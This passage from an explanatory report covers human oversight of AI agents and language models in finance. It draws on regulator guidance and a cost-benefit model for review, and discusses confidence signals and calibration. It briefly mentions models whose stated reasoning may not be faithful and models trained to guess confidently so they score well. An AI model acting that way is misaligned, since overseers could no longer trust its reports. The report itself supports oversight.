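- irreversible actions, such as making a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions the user has singled out, such as purchases above a certain amount.

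Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains a complicated backup command in plain language and says the command won't change the original database. IMDA suggests refusing the action by default if the system can't reach a supervisor.

The most detailed case study comes from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent handles these with the employee who asked, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle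 the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

Dayos uses a different unit of review for each of three risk levels. Actions in the lowest tier can be reversed, which can justify checking a sample instead of every case. But the case study doesn't give the scores that separate the tiers or the number of requests in an audit. The auditors also read the agent's reasoning and a confidence score. IMDA warns that stated reasoning may not be faithful, so the auditors would do better to check whether the employee got the right access.

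IMDA suggests checking whether human oversight still works by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping but, as with the approval rates for coding agents, the company can conclude little from it without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

### Six forms of oversight and the officials' doubts

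Sound Practice 10 in the FSB's June 2026 draft recommends human oversight suited to a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability, and describes six common forms of oversight.

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that monitors the system | An alert when accuracy falls too low |
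| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over a chat from a frustrated customer |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Overseeing agents |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Halting algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from the people affected | Reconsidering a refused loan |

A bank could combine several of these by letting a model write routine letters, having staff read those with a low confidence score, keeping the power to stop the model, and giving customers a number to call. Appeals are useful alongside review but are a poor substitute for it, because people can appeal only against mistakes they notice.

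For agents, the draft suggests prohibiting some actions and requiring approval for transactions above a certain value. It also recommends triggers, such as a drop in performance, for moving from one form of oversight to another. According to The Express Tribune, the final report of October 2026 calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent ask for approval. As DIGIT notes, firms can adapt the practices to their size and exposure, so each firm sets its own triggers.

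Alexander (2026) had already reported in May, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The executives wanted financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as the institutions would have done before generative AI.

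Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubts that firms can realistically have a person approve everything an agent does, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from February, record a similar concern from industry members of this advisory group, who said that keeping a human in the loop may become increasingly strained as firms adopt agents.

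The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* highlights a similar admission in the FSB's draft. According to the draft, agents can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, so another AI agent may sometimes have to help monitor those steps. That would reduce the reviewers' workload, but a person would still have to decide which alerts are worth reading.

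The officials' two complaints need different remedies. Breeden's is about capacity, which a bank can address by reviewing fewer items or hiring more people. The other is about accountability for the whole process. Hiring more reviewers doesn't provide that, because someone still has to choose what they review and justify the choice.

### What one check is worth

Under the guides, the level of review depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and, to some extent, whether review is practical, but not on the share of errors a reviewer will catch. The FSB and IMDA both want firms to assess whether oversight is effective, but neither explains how the result should change the amount of review. It should matter a great deal, because a reviewer who catches no errors is useless even when the potential harm is severe.

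The calculation uses four quantities:

- p, the chance that an item contains an error;
- d, the share of errors that a reviewer catches;
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches;
- c, the cost of checking one item.

If nobody checks an item, the expected loss, meaning the average over many similar items, is p × L. If somebody does, the organisation pays c and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses an error, so the total is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

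c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. If correcting an error also costs money, that cost must be subtracted from L. Rearranging the formula shows that a check pays for itself when the chance of error, p, is greater than c / (d × L).

### Ten thousand letters

Suppose the baker's bank uses a language model to write 10,000 letters a month to customers, and 2 percent contain a serious mistake, such as a wrong repayment date. An uncaught mistake costs €200 in compensation and staff time. Checking one letter costs €3, which pays for about four and a half minutes of work, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the mistakes.

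On average, a check costs €3 and prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × €200, or €2.40, so the bank would lose money by checking every letter. It might save money if it could pick out the riskier letters and check only those. Suppose software flags a tenth of the letters, and that tenth contains half of the 200 mistakes.

| | No review | Flagged tenth | Every letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters checked | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
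| Cost of checking | €0 | €3,000 | €30,000 |
| Mistakes that get through | 200 | 140 | 80 |
| Total cost at €200 per mistake | €40,000 | €31,000 | €46,000 |
| Total cost at €2,000 per mistake | €400,000 | €283,000 | €190,000 |

One flagged letter in ten is wrong, so checking a flagged letter prevents an average loss of €12. Among the other 9,000 letters, about one in 90 is wrong, so a check prevents an average loss of only €1.33. Review saves money here only because the flag picks out letters that are more likely to be wrong. If the bank checked a tenth of the letters at random, it would spend the same €3,000 on checks and catch about 12 mistakes. Its total cost would be €40,600, slightly more than if it had checked nothing.

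But the flag doesn't have to be very good. Checking the 1,000 flagged letters is worthwhile if they contain more than 25 of the 200 mistakes, and 1,000 letters chosen at random would contain about 20.

If the flag ranks letters instead of just dividing them in two, the bank can choose where to stop reviewing. Suppose the next riskiest thousand letters contain 40 mistakes and the thousand after that contain 20. Checking a letter is worth €4.80 in the first group and €2.40 in the second. The bank should therefore review only the riskiest two tenths of the letters, which lowers the total to €29,200.

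The answer changes with the cost of a mistake. Above €450 per mistake, unflagged letters are worth checking too, so at €2,000 full review is the cheapest of the three options in the table. Below €50, even the flagged tenth isn't worth reviewing.

### How tired reviewers change the answer

The table assumes that reviewers catch 60 percent of the mistakes however many letters they read. On that assumption, full review at €2,000 per mistake costs €93,000 less than reviewing only the flagged tenth. If reading ten times as many letters cuts the catch rate to 30 percent, 140 mistakes get through and full review costs €310,000. The bank would then do better to have alert reviewers check only the flagged letters, for €283,000. A drop of this size is plausible, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer and fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

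The reviewers catch 60 mistakes in both cases, so the bank gains no protection from the 9,000 extra checks, which cost €27,000. The tired reviewers find 30 mistakes in the unflagged letters but miss 30 in the flagged letters that they would have caught when fresh.

The formula alone would not show this. Even at a catch rate of 30 percent, checking an unflagged letter appears to be worth €6.67, more than twice its cost. The formula treats each letter separately, but every extra check may take some attention away from the others. A bank has to compare the totals for whole arrangements, using the catch rate it expects under each.

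In this example, full review remains cheaper than reviewing the flagged tenth as long as reviewers catch more than about 37 percent of the mistakes. The bank could also use shorter shifts to keep reviewers alert. If that raised the cost of a check to €5 but kept the catch rate at 60 percent, full review would cost €210,000, still well below €283,000.

### Where a flag can come from

The simplest flags come from outside the model. A program can compare every date and amount in a letter with the bank's records and flag any that differ. This catches only mistakes that conflict with the records, but it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. A flag can also reflect the size of the possible loss. A letter about a €400,000 mortgage may need a check when a letter confirming a new address does not, even if the model is equally likely to get either wrong. IMDA's checkpoints for high-stakes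 actions and the FSB's limits on transactions work this way.

One can ask the model how confident it is, or look at the probabilities it gave to the tokens it produced. Token probabilities can understate the model's confidence in a fact when there are several ways to state it. For example, "Your payment is due on 1 March" and "Please pay by 1 March" mean the same thing, so the model may give each a modest probability even if it is confident about the date.

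Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method runs the model several times on the same question, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ_m p(m) × ln p(m)

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If ten runs all give 1 March, H is 0. If seven give 1 March and three give 1 April, H is about 0.61, and the bank could flag the letter. Averaged over several models and sets of questions, the measure scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the wrong one as more uncertain about 79 percent of the time. These were older models, and the method has a blind spot that better models share. If the bank's instructions contain an outdated interest rate, the model will copy it into the letter in all ten runs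 and H will be 0.

A second model can do the flagging instead. This worked well for the physicians' traffic lights and for Anthropic's automated check of agents' commands, although researchers had planted most of the mistakes. A bank would have to test whether a second model does as well on the bank's letters, where mistakes are less obvious than a command to delete a database.

### How well a model's confidence tracks its errors

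A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the letters it rates as 90 percent certain, about 90 percent should be correct. Calibration alone does not make a useful flag, because the wrong letters need lower scores than the right ones. A model that rated every letter as 98 percent certain would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but the bank could not use its scores to choose which letters to read. Calibration matters when the bank wants to turn a score into p and compare it with a threshold.

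In 2025, Long Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and asked leading models to state their confidence in each answer. The models got most of the questions wrong but were usually confident. Their calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was above 70 percentage points. The researchers had kept only questions that earlier models failed to answer, so this figure overstates the problem for ordinary work. A model's confidence may be much more informative on routine letters.

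*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for models' overconfidence. Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who train for high scores teach models to guess.

In figures OpenAI published with the paper, o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of a set of difficult factual questions and got 75 percent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, with almost the same share of correct answers. Its refusals would be a valuable flag for review, since they removed most of the errors and few of the correct answers. But more than half of the answers it did give were wrong, so people would still have had to check every answer.

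The models' internals may contain a useful signal. Anthropic researchers who traced Haiku's computations found features that track whether a name is familiar. Those features might help detect an invented fact, but they seem less likely to show that the model copied the wrong date from a familiar-looking table.

A bank can test the signal on its own letters without settling the general question. It could check 1,000 of them thoroughly, rank them by confidence and count how many of the mistakes fall in the lowest tenth. Suppose it finds 20 mistakes, 10 of them in that tenth. The true share of mistakes in that tenth could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, but even the lower end is above the 12.5 percent at which reviewing the tenth becomes worthwhile. The bank should repeat the test after each update, since the same confidence score may mean something different in a new version of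 the model.

### Random samples of the remaining letters

The bank should also check some of the unflagged letters. On average, each of these checks costs more than the loss it prevents, but together they provide information about mistakes that the flag misses.

If an audit of n randomly chosen letters finds no mistakes, the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

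The limit is about 1 percent for a sample of 300 letters, as it was for the loan summaries, and about 0.1 percent for 3,000. The sample size needed depends very little on how many letters the bank sends, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for 100,000 letters as for 10,000.

This limit assumes that the auditors catch every mistake in the sample. If they catch only 60 percent, like the ordinary reviewers, and find no mistakes in 300 letters, the bank can conclude only that the mistake rate is probably below about 1.7 percent. The auditors therefore need to check more carefully than the daily reviewers do. Having two people check each letter separately, with more time, would cost €15 a letter, or €4,500 in total. The bank could run this audit every few months and use a cheaper sample in between.

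A cheaper sample can still reveal a sharp deterioration. If an update to the model raised the error rate from 2 to 6 percent, ordinary reviewers would find about 11 mistakes instead of 4 among 300 letters chosen from the whole month's output. The sample costs €900, and without review the additional mistakes would cost the bank €80,000 a month.

Small changes take longer to detect. If an audit finds 3 mistakes in 300 letters, the true rate could be anything from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Pooling several months of audits narrows the range, if the model and the kinds of letter have stayed the same.

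To measure the catch rate, the bank can plant 50 mistakes among the letters and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 30, the catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 percent. Random samples can't be used to measure the catch rate unless a more careful auditor reads the same letters afterwards.

### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

The idea behind the formula dates from 1957. C. K. Chow was studying machines that read printed characters, and worked out when a machine should leave a character for a person instead of guessing. Engineers call this a reject option. If rejecting a character carries a loss of c and a wrong guess carries a loss of L, the machine should reject the character whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c / L. In a 1970 paper, Chow worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

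Chow's threshold is the formula above with d equal to 1. It gives each refusal a fixed cost and doesn't allow for mistakes by whoever handles the refused character. With the bank's figures, Chow's threshold is an error chance of 1.5 percent. The bank's reviewers miss 40 percent of mistakes, which makes a check less valuable and raises the threshold to 2.5 percent.

Kalai and colleagues propose much the same approach for scoring language models. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t certain. It would get one point for a right answer and none for declining, and lose t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. It would then maximize its expected score by answering exactly when its certainty exceeds t. At the bank's threshold of t = 97.5 percent, a wrong answer loses 39 points.

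More recent research accounts for people being better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced learning to defer, in which a model learns to hand cases to a person based on how well that person would handle them. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) later developed a way to train the model and its referral rule together.

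Suppose a bank's model gets 8 percent of its letters about farm loans wrong and 5 percent of its letters about shop loans. The bank's reviewer knows little about farming. If she wrote the letters herself, she would get 10 percent of the farm letters wrong and only 1 percent of the shop letters. At €200 per mistake, giving her a shop letter prevents an average loss of €8, while giving her a farm letter adds an average loss of €4. She should get the shop letters, and the bank should look for someone who knows about farming to review the others. A system that selects letters only by the model's uncertainty would refer the farm letters to her first.

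To do this, the bank needs records of how well the reviewer does on each kind of letter when she hasn't seen the model's draft. It may not have many, and they become less useful when she gains experience or leaves.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Reviewers sometimes turn a correct output into a wrong one, as physicians did when they overruled the heart-sound system while it still worked well. If a reviewer spoils a share w of the correct letters, and each costs as much as an undetected mistake, a check is worth making only when

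p × d × L − (1 − p) × w × L > c

This can reverse the result. Suppose reviewers introduce mistakes into 1 percent of correct letters and each mistake costs €2,000. Full review catches 120 mistakes but adds 98 new ones, which raise its total cost from €190,000 to €386,000. Reviewing only the flagged tenth adds only 9 mistakes and costs €301,000 in total. On average, checking an unflagged letter would do harm even if the check were free.

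The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. Suppose the model makes no mistakes for 49 months, and in the fiftieth, somebody enters the wrong interest rate and all 10,000 letters are wrong. The long-run error rate is still 2 percent, so the formula still gives a check a value of €2.40, too little to justify review. Yet reading five letters before each month's batch went out would cost €15 a month and give reviewers a 99 percent chance of catching the wrong batch, which would prevent a loss of €2 million. The 99 percent figure assumes that each letter is an independent chance to notice the mistake. A reviewer who doesn't know the correct rate will miss it in all five letters.

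How much to review also depends on whose losses the bank counts. A wrong repayment date may cost the bank €200 and the customer €1,500. If the bank counts only its own loss, it will review only the tenth of letters that are flagged. The combined loss of €1,700 would justify checking every letter, as long as the reviewers stayed alert. The bank's own figure may also be too low because many customers never complain. If only one in ten does, the bank pays for a tenth of the harm it causes.

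Some harm has no obvious price. A letter may wrongly tell a widow that she must repay her husband's debts, and a refund would not make up for weeks of fear. The bank can still use the formula to calculate how highly it would have to value the harm from such a letter for a check to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the figure is €5,000. A manager who decides against the check should be ready to defend a lower figure before an ombudsman. One person would then answer for how the bank chose its numbers as well as for the letters, which is part of what the officials asked for in May.

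Legal rights don't depend on the result of the calculation. If the law lets the baker demand that a person reconsider an automated refusal, the bank can't reply that the check would cost more than it is likely to save. The formula can only help the bank decide on review beyond what the law requires. Unlike checking a letter for mistakes, hearing from the baker can also reveal facts that aren't in the file, such as that a burst pipe closed the bakery in February and March.
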